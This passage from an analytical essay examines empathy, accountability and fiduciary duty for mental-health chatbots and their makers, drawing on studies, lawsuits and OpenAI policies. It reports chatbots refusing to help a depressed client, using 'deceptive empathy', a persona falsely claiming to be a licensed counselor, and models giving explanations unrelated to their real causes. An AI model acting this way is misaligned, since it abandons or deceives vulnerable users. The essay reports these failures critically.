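Ratings may be a poor guide to what people do. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes one such mismatch, and Rubin's participants also consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement. Premise 1 is about relying on concern, so evidence about behavior should count for more than ratings.

### Licenses that customers hardly notice

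Researchers can observe behavior more directly in markets where customers learn that someone has a license. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020) studied more than a million requests on a large American website where people hire painters, interior designers and others to work on their homes. Professionals could upload proof of a license, but customers saw a badge only after the website had checked it, typically about six days later. The delay's length was more or less random, which let the researchers separate the effect of the badge from the effect of having a license.

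The badge had no statistically significant effect on a professional's chance of getting the job, but a first customer review raised it sharply. In the study's national survey of people who had recently bought such services, fewer than 1% named licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone. Only 61% were sure that the person they hired had a license, and most of those found out when they signed the contract.

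If people ignore a license shown on their screen, it seems unlikely that many patients think about a nurse's registration when she asks about their pain. But the comparison between home improvement and health care is limited. A customer can usually see whether a room is well painted, and can read earlier customers' reviews. In the 2024 published version of their study, Farronato and colleagues found some evidence that customers treat reviews and licenses as substitutes. Patients are much less able to judge treatment, as Arrow pointed out, so reviews of doctors should be a poorer substitute for licensing.

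Patients also rarely have to choose between a licensed doctor and an unlicensed one, so they can take the license for granted. Some of the website's customers may have done the same and learned nothing new from the badge. A better test would examine how people react when they learn that a professional has *no* license. If Bachmann and Inkpen are right that the law works best in the background, people would react little to a badge but strongly to learning that a professional is unlicensed.

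The study also found that stricter licensing rules were associated with higher prices but not with more satisfied customers. This is evidence about whether licensing protects people, rather than whether they notice it. But as the researchers acknowledge, customer ratings would miss rare disasters and hidden faults, and those are a large part of what patients need protection from.

### Who stands behind an AI adviser

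Patients talk about accountability when researchers ask them about AI. In focus groups for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients consistently wanted a doctor to be responsible for medical decisions, and one said, "There has to be a physician behind it." Norwegian patients in *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* wanted a professional to give a second opinion on the AI's assessment because they thought it would be easier to hold a human accountable than to blame a machine.

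These comments are the most direct support for premise 2 as a description of patients. They also fit the idea that people take accountability for granted until something threatens it. But almost anyone would think about blame in a conversation about machines making mistakes over cancer, so the comments may not show what patients have in mind during their own care.

People may also infer accountability from a kind manner. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), an interview study of people who use general-purpose chatbots for their mental health, suggests that users may associate humanlike conversation with the legal protections that cover what they tell a licensed professional. If so, the chatbot's manner leads these users both to accept its concern and to assume that protections exist, and premise 2 has the order wrong for them.

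The best experiment on whether people act on advice comes from a German savings bank. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) invited customers visiting a branch to invest in personal loans with money the study provided. Each customer made a first decision, received advice, and could then revise the decision. Some got advice from an AI system. Others got it from a banker who had seen the AI system's recommendation and had the final say on what to advise, but only some of these customers knew that AI was involved.

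Customers followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker had the final say than when it came from AI alone, especially for riskier loans. Knowing that the banker had used AI made no significant difference. An additional online experiment indicated that people were responding to emotional trust in the source of the advice. There was no evidence that they expected better advice from a banker and an AI system together.

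This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people judge only competence, but its bearing on accountability is less clear. People may be comforted by a banker's involvement partly because the banker would have to explain a bad recommendation. Yang and colleagues did not vary whether the banker or the bank would be held accountable for a mistake, so their experiment can't distinguish this reason from a simple preference for people.

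Surveys about medical AI have compared supervision with other safeguards. Bracic and colleagues asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that an AI system would diagnose from a photograph. Each person made six choices, each between two versions of the visit. People were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, added 11.1 points, as did certification by the Mayo Clinic, while certification by the local hospital added 7.8.

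Performance had the largest effect on people's choices. They were 32.5 points more likely to choose a system that did better than a specialist than one that did worse than a general practitioner. That quality gap is very large, so the survey doesn't prove that people generally care more about performance than about oversight. A system as good as a general practitioner gained 19.1 points over a worse one, about the same as the gain from having a clinician in the room.

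Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, got similar results when they showed 340 American patients different labels for a smartwatch that detects an irregular heartbeat. Four kinds of information each raised the likelihood that patients would trust the watch by 14.1% to 19.3%: regulatory approval, high accuracy, a statement that the patient's own provider had checked the results, and evidence that the watch improved on usual care. It mattered less whether the company audited the device proactively or reactively.

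So people like to know that someone is checking the machine, perhaps because a clinician in the room might catch a mistake, offer reassurance, or be someone to complain about afterwards. Participants in these experiments weren't told who would be liable if the advice was wrong. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), which simulated academic advising, suggests that people still held the human adviser responsible when an AI system corrected her. But it infers this from how much they trusted each of them, without asking who they thought was responsible.

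Other evidence suggests that accountability isn't enough to keep people's trust. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* cites a randomized American survey in which people trusted doctors less, and were less willing to seek their help, when the doctors' profiles mentioned AI-assisted diagnosis. Yet a doctor who uses AI can still be sued or lose her license. In two experiments with invented medical cases, Schaffernak and colleagues (2026) found that people accepted AI support more readily when they could see that the doctor still made her own decision. Patients seem to want doctors to make the decisions they are accountable for.

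### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would vary the source and the accountability independently. Researchers could recruit people who had been sleeping badly and send them all the same reply, which would express concern, ask personal questions about mood and drinking, and promise a treatment plan within two days. Half of the participants would believe that a person had written it, and half that an AI system had. Within each half, some would learn that a named clinic had to send the plan and would be liable for harmful advice, while the rest would learn that nobody had any duty to follow up.

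The researchers would measure how many of the personal questions participants answered, and whether participants waited for the plan or looked for help elsewhere. They would also ask participants to rate the empathy of each reply, to see whether people rely most on the replies they rate highest.

If people accept concern because of accountability, they should disclose more and wait longer when the clinic is liable, whoever they think wrote the reply. If they mainly want someone to feel concern, they should do so when the reply is labeled as human, and the clinic's liability should make little difference. If they respond to the wording, all four groups should behave alike. Habit could also produce that result, so the researchers might have to repeat the experiment in an unfamiliar setting.

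People might also take the clinic's willingness to accept liability as a sign that its advice is good. To prevent this, every participant should see the same record of past performance, such as 95 plans out of 100 arriving on time. Any remaining effect of liability would then show that people value a guarantor beyond a track record. Another group could learn that the human writer answers hundreds of messages from a script and doesn't get personally involved, which would help separate the effect of the writer being human from the effect of the writer feeling concern.

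The clinic's liability may well matter only for the AI system, because people already assume that somebody is accountable for a human professional. If liability had an effect of 0.34 standard deviations on reliance on the AI system and no effect on reliance on the person, the experiment would need about 1,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The group with no guarantor would be difficult to arrange, because researchers have duties to the people they study. If a participant in that group wrote that he was thinking of suicide, the researchers would have to act. They could limit the study to minor problems, watch every reply and explain the deception afterwards, but then the study would not show how people behave when they are in serious trouble.

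If people relied on the AI system just as much after learning that nobody had to follow up, a disclaimer saying so would do little to protect them.

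## What stands behind a chatbot's expression of concern

Suppose the man with the sleeping pills says nothing to his counselor. Instead, on Thursday night, he tells ChatGPT that he has been saving up the pills and plans to take them on Saturday, after his sister flies home. ChatGPT replies that it is so sorry he is in this much pain and that he doesn't have to face it alone.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts before her death, but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her therapist would have had a duty to act on such a disclosure.

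### Who could act, and who would have to answer

If the man had told his counselor, she would have been able to act, and answerable and punishable if she didn't. With a chatbot, these three properties can belong to different parties. A party is *able to act* if it has some way to bring about protective action. It is *answerable* if it owes that action, so that others can demand an explanation if the action doesn't happen. It is *punishable* if someone can impose a penalty that gives it a reason to do better.

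The model, the trained program that writes ChatGPT's replies, can do some of what the counselor does. It can ask how many pills the man has, help him write a safety plan and give him a crisis line number. It can alert another person only if the company has given it a way to.

But the model isn't answerable, because it owes him nothing. If his sister later asked it why it hadn't pressed him about the pills, it would produce a fluent explanation that might have little to do with what caused its reply. It can't be punished either, because it has no license or money to lose. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, could retrain it, and that might well fix the fault. But retraining changes the model itself, whereas the threat of a sanction gives a practitioner a reason to act differently without changing who she is.

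A chatbot's developer trains the model, and its deployer offers it to users. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT. When a start-up builds a wellness app on another company's model, each company can blame the other for a bad reply.

Usually no clinician is involved. The man's counselor can't be at fault for ignoring messages she never saw. If her clinic had given him a chatbot to use between sessions and arranged for its alerts to reach her, she might be accountable for failing to read one.

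| | Able to act | Answerable | Punishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Partly, by asking, advising and referring | No | No |
| Developer | Yes, through training and testing | Could be | Could be |
| Deployer | Yes, by detecting danger and contacting people | Could be | Could be |
| Clinician | Only if she learns of the message | Yes, to her own patients | Yes |

The table uses "could be" because courts are still deciding what these companies owe their users. Companies can have such duties, since they already pay damages and obey court orders.

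### How chatbots have handled people in distress

The best-known study of chatbots as counselors is *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), from Brown University. It followed seven trained peer counselors for 18 months. The counselors instructed large language models (LLMs) to follow cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people question unhelpful thoughts, and used the models to counsel themselves in 110 sessions. Three licensed psychologists then judged 27 simulated sessions, in which a model responded to clients' messages from published transcripts of human counseling.

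The researchers identified 15 kinds of ethical violation. Some involved ignoring a client's culture or lecturing instead of listening. In one simulated session, a client believed her father wished she had never been born, and the model's reply was sympathetic to the belief instead of questioning it. In another, a client wrote about feeling lonely and depressed. The model answered that it could not help and suggested talking to a professional or a trusted person. One of the psychologists called this abandonment and said the model should have given the number of a crisis line, with compassion.

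Iftikhar and colleagues use the term "deceptive empathy" for phrases such as "I understand" that create a false sense of emotional connection. They argue that a model deceives whenever it refers to itself, because it has no self. By that argument, a chatbot would deceive the man by telling him "I'm a computer program and can't call anyone," even though that is true. A better test is whether the phrase leads him to expect understanding or help that he won't get. The tired nurse's "I'm worried about you" passes this test because she calls the doctor.

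Human counselors can lose their licenses for violating professional standards, while no board oversees a chatbot. This difference matters even though boards rarely act, because boards also decide who may practice. On Character.AI, a persona called Therapist claimed to be a licensed counselor and had more than 40 million conversations. A small notice below the conversations told users to treat everything the persona wrote as fiction.

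The Brown study shows what can go wrong but not how often, and it didn't compare the models' violations with those of human counselors. The newest models it tested are also well behind those of late 2026. *When Support Crosses the Line*, an October 2026 test in the Chinese context, suggests the problem persists. It pooled results from seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In scenarios about competence and referral, 15% of first replies violated ethical standards. Among conversations that started acceptably, 55% went wrong later, so testing only first replies would miss most of these failures.

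*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) compared how 17 licensed therapists and several chatbots responded to the same scripted messages from two invented clients, one of whom became suicidal. Therapists asked clients to say more 6.6 times on average, compared with 3.4 times for the chatbots. The chatbots made more than twice as many suggestions as the therapists and offered reassurance 1.6 times on average, compared with 0.2 times for the therapists.

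Only three of the seven chatbots tested gave the suicidal client a specific number to call, and two of those did so late. The therapists read transcripts from three of the chatbots and were alarmed that the chatbots didn't properly assess the risk, which would have meant asking about the client's plan, intent and means. One therapist said she would stay on the phone until the client had reached help. Although the chatbots displayed more concern than the therapists, they did less to protect the client.

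The chatbots in this study date from May 2024. Newer ones may well ask better questions, because training can change what a model writes. But staying with the man until someone arrives depends on what the company has arranged.

### Accountability without feelings or motives

The law can hold a company responsible for a program that feels nothing. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the problem that liability often depends on intent. AI programs don't have intentions as humans do, so a company might escape liability by using one to do the work.

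Ayres and Balkin treat an AI program as an agent working for people and companies, and hold those people and companies responsible. They propose objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what the defendant had in mind, as negligence law does. The people and companies would have to take reasonable care in designing, training and using the program, or the highest care if it does a fiduciary's job.

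They also explain that this is fair because when the law considers a defendant's state of mind, it often does so to protect human liberty. For example, people might avoid criticizing politicians if they could lose a lawsuit over an honest mistake. A program has no liberty to protect, and fear of a lawsuit doesn't make it hold back.

On this approach, a court would ask whether a company taking reasonable care would have released a chatbot that replied to the man as ChatGPT did. The court could hold the company accountable without deciding whether ChatGPT was sorry for him or had any motive.

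Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human with an AI agent. This principle is easier to apply to a clinic that replaces its counselors with a chatbot than to ChatGPT, because it isn't clear whom ChatGPT replaces. A counselor has a heavy duty, but a friend may have none. They avoid this problem with another basis for liability, under which anyone who hosts a program for others must make it reasonably safe against foreseeable harm. OpenAI can hardly call suicidal users unforeseeable, since it has published an estimate of how many there are. But courts would still have to decide what reasonable safety requires, without the settled professional practice that expert witnesses describe in cases about counselors.

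A different objection is that an entity without obligations can't be trusted, however well it behaves. Hawley thought trust requires a commitment. If so, the man could rely on ChatGPT but not trust it, because a model can't take on commitments.

This seems right about the model, but the argument about backing requires only that his reliance be reasonable, and a company's duties could help make it so. The objection does show why some warm phrases are risky. "I'm here for you" sounds like a commitment, but nobody at the company may have agreed to keep it. Ayres and Balkin would hold a company to contracts that its AI agent makes without the company's knowledge. By extension, if ChatGPT told the man that it would check on him on Saturday, the law could treat that as OpenAI's promise.

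Gervais and Nay (2026) likewise argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law can take an AI system's conduct seriously without making the system a legal person. Their framework separates a system's legal status from which people or companies its conduct should count against, and they apply it to wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider.

This still requires someone to hold responsible. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan observes that nonhuman legal persons, from corporations to Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders who can be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. Some AI agents have no identifiable human in that position. The man could have nobody to sue if an anonymous person ran the chatbot from downloaded files, but a well-known company runs ChatGPT.

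### What OpenAI does when a user seems at risk

OpenAI has gradually added some of the safeguards that a counselor's duties would require. ChatGPT should respond to the man's message by encouraging him to seek help and showing him a local crisis line. But according to Briefly's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its models failed to direct people to such resources 9% of the time.

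Since May 2026, an adult user has also been able to name one person for OpenAI to alert. Under the process described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the man would have to choose his sister in his settings, and she would have to accept within a week. If automated systems then detected a serious risk, ChatGPT would tell him that OpenAI might notify her and encourage him to contact her himself. A small team of trained reviewers would read the conversation. If they agreed the risk looked serious, his sister would get a short message that mentioned self-harm and asked her to check on him, without quoting what he had written.

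OpenAI says it tries to complete these reviews in under an hour. That could be fast enough to reach his sister before her flight, but only if he had set up the feature before he needed it. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that setup could be challenging for someone in crisis. In the announcement, OpenAI also doesn't commit to checking afterwards whether he is safe, which his counselor would have to do.

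OpenAI contacts the police mainly about threats to other people. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) says the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. This policy is defensible, because a user who expects the police to come may not mention that he is suicidal. But if he hasn't named a contact, his safety depends on whether he calls the crisis line himself.

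Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can get alerts about acute distress, but in October 2026 the Los Angeles Times covered a report that ChatGPT's safeguards had failed to alert parents (Chakarian, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). Staffing may also be a problem. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

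### Why most alarms would be false

Human review is hard to provide at this scale because few users are at risk at any one time, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical group of 1,000,000 users, 1,500 are at risk, a proportion that matches OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. A detector that caught 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people who are at risk and 9,985 who are not.

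- It correctly flags 90% of 1,500, or 1,350 people, and misses 150.
- It wrongly flags 1% of 998,500, or 9,985 people.
- Of the 11,335 people it flags, 1,350 are at risk, which is about 12%.

OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. At that scale, this detector would flag about nine million people a week. If each review took five minutes, OpenAI would need around 19,000 full-time reviewers.

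A stricter detector would leave fewer flags to review but miss more people. If it flagged 0.01% of users who weren't at risk and half of those who were, it would produce about 100 false flags and 750 correct ones. About 88% of flags would be correct, but the other 750 people at risk would get no review.

The best threshold depends on what action it triggers. Showing a crisis line to nine people who don't need it does little harm, and it's worth doing if a tenth person needs it. Sending police to ten homes to find one person at risk is much harder to justify.

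A second check helps a great deal. Suppose ChatGPT asked everyone the first detector flagged whether they had a plan and the means to carry it out, and this removed 90% of the false flags and kept 90% of the true ones. That would leave 1,215 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so about 55% of the remaining flags would be correct. People may not answer honestly, and the real numbers could be much worse. But the therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study wanted chatbots to ask these questions, and asking them would also make better use of human reviewers.

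### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for activity related to gun violence. OpenAI banned the user but didn't tell the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Police say that on February 10, 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school.

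Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that some members of OpenAI's safety team had urged the company to alert the authorities. OpenAI has said the account's activity fell below its threshold for a police report at the time. The attacker had opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

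The parents of an injured girl sued in March 2026, families of seven victims sued in April, and 30 more people who were at the school filed complaints in September. According to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, the central allegation of the September complaints is that the team responsible for public relations overruled investigators who wanted to contact the police. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied this, saying that the head of that team had no part in the decision and that public relations was not a factor.

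If the complaints are right, the case resembles Tarasoff, where a therapist's superior overruled him. Even in OpenAI's version of events, the detector worked and people reviewed what it found, so a better detector would not have helped with the first account. The failure, if there was one, was in deciding what to do next.

That decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other accounts looked equally alarming that June but led to no violence, and it's unclear what the Canadian police would have done with a report eight months before the attack. Both uncertainties are reasons for someone independent to examine the decision, but no one outside the company had that job. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at such safety systems are those who make money from them.

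OpenAI now says it will go to the police even if a user has not stated a target, means and time. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, the company made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline. Without knowing how many cases its staff considered, or how many referrals turned out to be justified, outsiders can't tell whether 200 is too many or too few. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that the company will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. The report could include some of this information, though OpenAI will choose what goes in it.

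### Developers' codes as role norms

AI developers also publish documents, somewhat like professional codes, that describe how their models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its document, the Model Spec, around five values, including care, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent. The Model Spec treats a user's instructions as usually, though not always, the clearest sign of what that person values, an exception that matters when a man says he wants to die.

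The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude is closer to a role norm. It suggests that Claude consider what a conscientious professional would do in its position. It also tells Claude to point people to emergency services when a life is at risk, even if the business deploying it has instructed otherwise. A nurse's duty to a patient similarly holds despite contrary orders from a manager.

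These codes may do more good than their lack of outside enforcement suggests. Training and clear expectations seem to do more than lawsuits to keep human professionals careful, and developers use the codes in training their models. If that training works, Claude will give the man an emergency number even if Anthropic faces no threat of a penalty.

But a nursing student has to satisfy examiners and a regulator, while an AI developer writes the model's code of conduct, trains the model on it, judges the result and can change the code at any time. Outsiders can test a model and publish its failures, but there is no register they could have it removed from. The man can't report a breach of the Model Spec to anything like California's Board of Behavioral Sciences.

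Courts and consumer regulators could give the codes some force by treating them as promises to the public, or as evidence of what a company considered reasonable. This would work best for specific rules. An outsider can check whether a chatbot gave a suicidal user a crisis line's number, but showing that a model failed to care is much harder. Companies that expected courts to use their codes this way would also have a reason to write vaguer ones.

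### Removing the warm words

If nobody will take responsibility for a chatbot's displays of concern, the company could remove them. ChatGPT would then answer the man without claiming to be sorry, worried or there for him. The Brown study offers some support for this, since all the practitioners in it considered simulated warmth and self-disclosure unethical design features. A company can also change a model's tone much sooner than legislators can create a regulator.

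But the same practitioners also complained that replies to suicidal thoughts felt cold and dismissive, and the psychologist who objected to abandonment wanted compassion along with the crisis number. The therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study generally preferred the warmer, more conversational chatbots and thought ChatGPT sounded robotic. A man who gets a robotic reply may close the window before he sees the crisis number. He may also be less willing to mention the pills next time, and then neither ChatGPT nor OpenAI's reviewers would have anything to act on.

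Warmth may matter less in an emergency. For the scenario with the suicidal client, the therapists ranked ChatGPT above two companion chatbots whose tone they had liked better. This is weak evidence because it comes from 17 therapists and one scenario, but it fits their view that someone in danger needs clear directions.

A company could also remove only the claims the chatbot makes about itself, such as "I'm so worried about you" and "I'm here for you." ChatGPT could still tell the man that he sounds exhausted and that having the pills in the house puts him in danger, and ask whether his sister could take them away tonight. This reply would keep the judgment that the nurse's "I'm worried about you" can express, without the feeling or the implied promise. Some users would miss the warmth, especially those who talk to a chatbot because they are lonely. Researchers could test whether people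 who get this kind of reply disclose less or ignore the crisis line more often.

Making a chatbot's wording neutral should not release a company from its other duties, even if the company argues that a neutral chatbot never invited anyone to rely on it. The man has still told ChatGPT about the pills and about Saturday, and OpenAI's systems can detect the danger just as well whatever the tone of the reply.

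## Fiduciary loyalty, from doctors to AI companies

The law treats loyalty as separate from competence. A chatbot could spot every emergency and word every reply carefully even if its maker designed it to put the company's interests ahead of the user's. The difference is easiest to see with a human professional.

Suppose the counselor assesses the man with the pills properly, makes a safety plan with him, and refers him to a psychiatric clinic that sees him the same evening and treats him well. The clinic pays her $500 for every client she sends. Another clinic, just as good, is nearer his home and charges less, but she doesn't mention it.

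The man would struggle to sue her for negligence, because her care was competent and he got better. He could still feel betrayed if he found out about the $500. When she told him she was worried and wanted him to go to that clinic, he took this as part of her concern for him, but the $500 had helped shape her advice.

A duty of loyalty forbids self-dealing, or using a position of trust to profit at the other person's expense without their consent. It also requires her to disclose conflicts of interest, so she would at least have had to tell him about the payment. A related duty of confidentiality forbids her to sell what he told her or use it for her own ends.

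Unlike negligence, disloyalty doesn't have to cause harm. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), gives the example of a lawyer who trades stocks on information from a client. The lawyer has breached the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing.

A disloyal fiduciary may have to hand over what she gained, which is a weak deterrent by itself. If the chance of anyone finding out about the $500 is one in ten, the counselor can expect to lose only $50 of it. The total penalty would have to exceed $5,000 for the expected loss to outweigh the payment. Courts can add punitive damages to make up the difference.

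### Whether doctors are fiduciaries

The law professor Nita Farahany is only partly right about doctors when she says, "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn't." Daniel Solove, another law professor, quotes her with approval on the website of his company, TeachPrivacy.

*Why Physicians Are Fiduciaries for Their Patients* (Mehlman, 2015) argues for holding doctors to a fiduciary duty. Doctors can take advantage of patients because they know more and patients may be unconscious, frightened or in pain. Patients could protect themselves by getting second opinions, but these use up money they need for treatment. If the law makes doctors put patients first, patients can spend less on checking up on them. This is close to premise 2, because on both views a legal duty makes it reasonable not to check.

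Mehlman quotes courts in about 40 states that describe doctors' duties in fiduciary or similar terms. In 1967 Washington's highest court called the doctor-patient relationship "a fiduciary one of the highest degree". Under the American Medical Association's ethics rules, a doctor whose financial interest conflicts with her responsibilities to a patient must resolve the conflict in the patient's favor.

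But Zubrzycki's 2021 working draft, *Fiduciary Status and Professional Identity*, shows that courts often call doctors fiduciaries without enforcing the duty. Courts in three states have said explicitly that doctors are not fiduciaries. In another ten, courts say that doctors are or may be fiduciaries but don't let patients sue them for breach of fiduciary duty. Mehlman quotes a 1981 opinion in which Illinois's highest court noted that numerous cases call the doctor-patient relationship fiduciary. Yet Zubrzycki cites a federal bankruptcy court that in 2010 could find no reported Illinois decision allowing a claim against a doctor for breach of fiduciary duty.

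One reason is that judges think malpractice law already covers such claims. In *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000), the US Supreme Court reasoned that if patients could bring fiduciary claims over the treatment decisions of doctors in a health maintenance organization, every such claim would amount to a malpractice claim. The Court was interpreting a federal statute on employee benefits, but Zubrzycki reports that other courts have applied its reasoning more widely. The reasoning makes sense when a patient complains of bad treatment, but it fails in the case of the counselor's $500, where the treatment was good.

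Courts enforce loyalty in a few areas. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California let a patient sue his doctor for failing to disclose a financial interest in the patient's tissue, which the doctor had used to develop a profitable cell line. Courts also punish some breaches of confidentiality, and a few have barred doctors from talking privately to a patient's opponents in a lawsuit. But the duty to get informed consent is narrower than loyalty would suggest, since doctors ordinarily don't have to disclose their own errors or inexperience. Marc Rodwin, whom Zubrzycki quotes, concluded that the law holds doctors accountable as fiduciaries "only in restricted situations".

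Hospitals owe even less. Hall (2019), in *Fiduciary Principles in Health Care*, reports that courts regard private hospitals as ordinary commercial enterprises, not as fiduciaries. Yet a hospital decides how many nurses are on the ward and may decide what its doctors earn bonuses for. A company that runs a chatbot is more like a hospital than a doctor, so a proposal that AI companies owe users the loyalty health care already owes patients would demand more of them than the law requires of hospitals.

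In *Against Fiduciary Utopianism*, Sam Halabi argues that experience with doctors' fiduciary duties should discourage anyone who wants to extend such duties to judges, parents, friends and others. He thinks courts have handled doctors' conflicts of interest badly because claims about loyalty get mixed up with claims about care, the parties settle, and judges rarely enforce the high standards they announce. Legislators and regulators have done better by investigating where the conflicts come from and writing rules for them, often with doctors' help. He fears that adding more general duties would get in the way of such rules.

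The counselor's $500 supports him. California specifically bans payments to health professionals for referrals, so a prosecutor or licensing board can act without a theory of loyalty. But somebody has to think of a conflict before banning it. Few legislators had probably worried about doctors patenting their patients' cells when the Moore case arose, and a general duty gave the patient grounds to sue. Specific rules seem better for conflicts people already understand, which makes the choice harder for a technology as new as chatbots.

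### Loyalty as professional identity

Although courts rarely enforce doctors' loyalty, Zubrzycki suggests that it is still worth calling them fiduciaries because the label affects how they see themselves. A doctor learns from it that society expects her to put patients first, and that doing so is a duty and not a favor. The label can also help her decide close cases, and if an employer wants her to discharge patients too early, she can answer that she has a duty to resist.

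On this account, the original version of premise 2 is mostly wrong about loyalty, because it relied on enforceable duties. The reworded version, which relied on selection, training, colleagues and clear duties, still holds. A patient can reasonably assume that his doctor isn't steering him toward an expensive operation for the money, mainly because most doctors would be ashamed to do it.

Zubrzycki presents this idea as exploratory, and it may overstate how much the legal label matters. The care workers in Johnson's study sided with residents because they saw caring as part of their nature. Zubrzycki says that nursing assistants and home health aides often act like fiduciaries without the legal status, though she thinks having it might strengthen their position.

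Shame is also a poor safeguard against influence that a professional doesn't notice. The counselor may sincerely believe that she prefers the clinic for its staff. If she is wrong about her reasons, the man can't tell from her manner, because she is worried about him and does think the clinic is best. Rules against payments are more useful here than her conscience or his judgment of her sincerity.

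An AI company has less of this protection. Its product managers don't join a profession whose members expect them to put users first, and whoever sets their targets may reward them for keeping people in the app. A legal duty of loyalty might still help in the way Zubrzycki describes. An employee who objected to a manipulative feature could argue that it was unlawful, which may persuade colleagues more than calling it unkind.

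### Information fiduciaries

The idea of making technology companies fiduciaries is older than chatbots. On TeachPrivacy, Solove traces it to the Canadian scholar Ian Kerr in 2001 and to his own 2004 book on privacy. Jack Balkin gave the idea its best-known form in 2016. He argued that companies with special power over people through their data are *information fiduciaries* and should have special duties not to harm the interests of the people whose information they collect, use and sell.

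Balkin also had a constitutional reason for using fiduciary law. The First Amendment limits how far American governments can restrict what companies do with information, but he argued that it leaves more room to regulate fiduciaries. The same argument could matter for chatbots, because a law governing which expressions of concern a company may program into them would likely face a free-speech challenge.

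Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2019 that directors of an ordinary American company already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. If the company makes money by keeping people online and selling advertisers access to them, they argued, its directors may be unable to serve users loyally without neglecting shareholders.

Genasci Smith and colleagues answer that duties to patients and clients in health care and finance already coexist with duties to shareholders, and sometimes override them. As a point of law, this seems right. Directors may not break the law to increase profits, so if a statute put users first, directors who obeyed it would not be betraying shareholders. (The example of health care is weaker than it looks, since courts don't treat hospitals as fiduciaries.)

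But Khan and Pozen's objection also implies that a company whose revenue depends on conduct a duty forbids will try to have courts read the duty narrowly, and the history of doctors' loyalty suggests it might succeed. A doctor can usually earn a living without exploiting her patients, but a company that sells attention may have no other source of revenue, so a real duty of loyalty would mean changing what it charges for.

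### When a chatbot's manner creates the duty

In the April 2026 article *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks argues that the information fiduciary proposal failed because it applied to the wrong companies. Fiduciary law has always required a defined purpose, a real delegation from the person relying on the fiduciary, and a vulnerability that comes from trust. A social network has none of these; users don't give Facebook a task the way clients give a lawyer a case. But companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, and these systems encourage the kind of trust that fiduciary law protects.

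Marks would have courts decide whether a duty exists by looking at how the company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it. What an AI system writes can therefore help create the duty. The deployer has to meet that duty because the deployer put the system in front of a vulnerable person.

The deployer would then owe three duties:

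- Loyalty would forbid self-dealing, kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance.
- Care would require competence that matches what the company built the system to do and what it can actually do.
- Confidentiality would stop the company from selling or disclosing what users share in the course of the relationship, unless they authorize it.

These duties would cover only the tasks the system had taken on. A company whose chatbot helps people sleep would not owe them a doctor's duties. But it could not use boilerplate terms of service to disclaim the duties it did have, because otherwise it could profit from users' trust while refusing the responsibility that goes with it.

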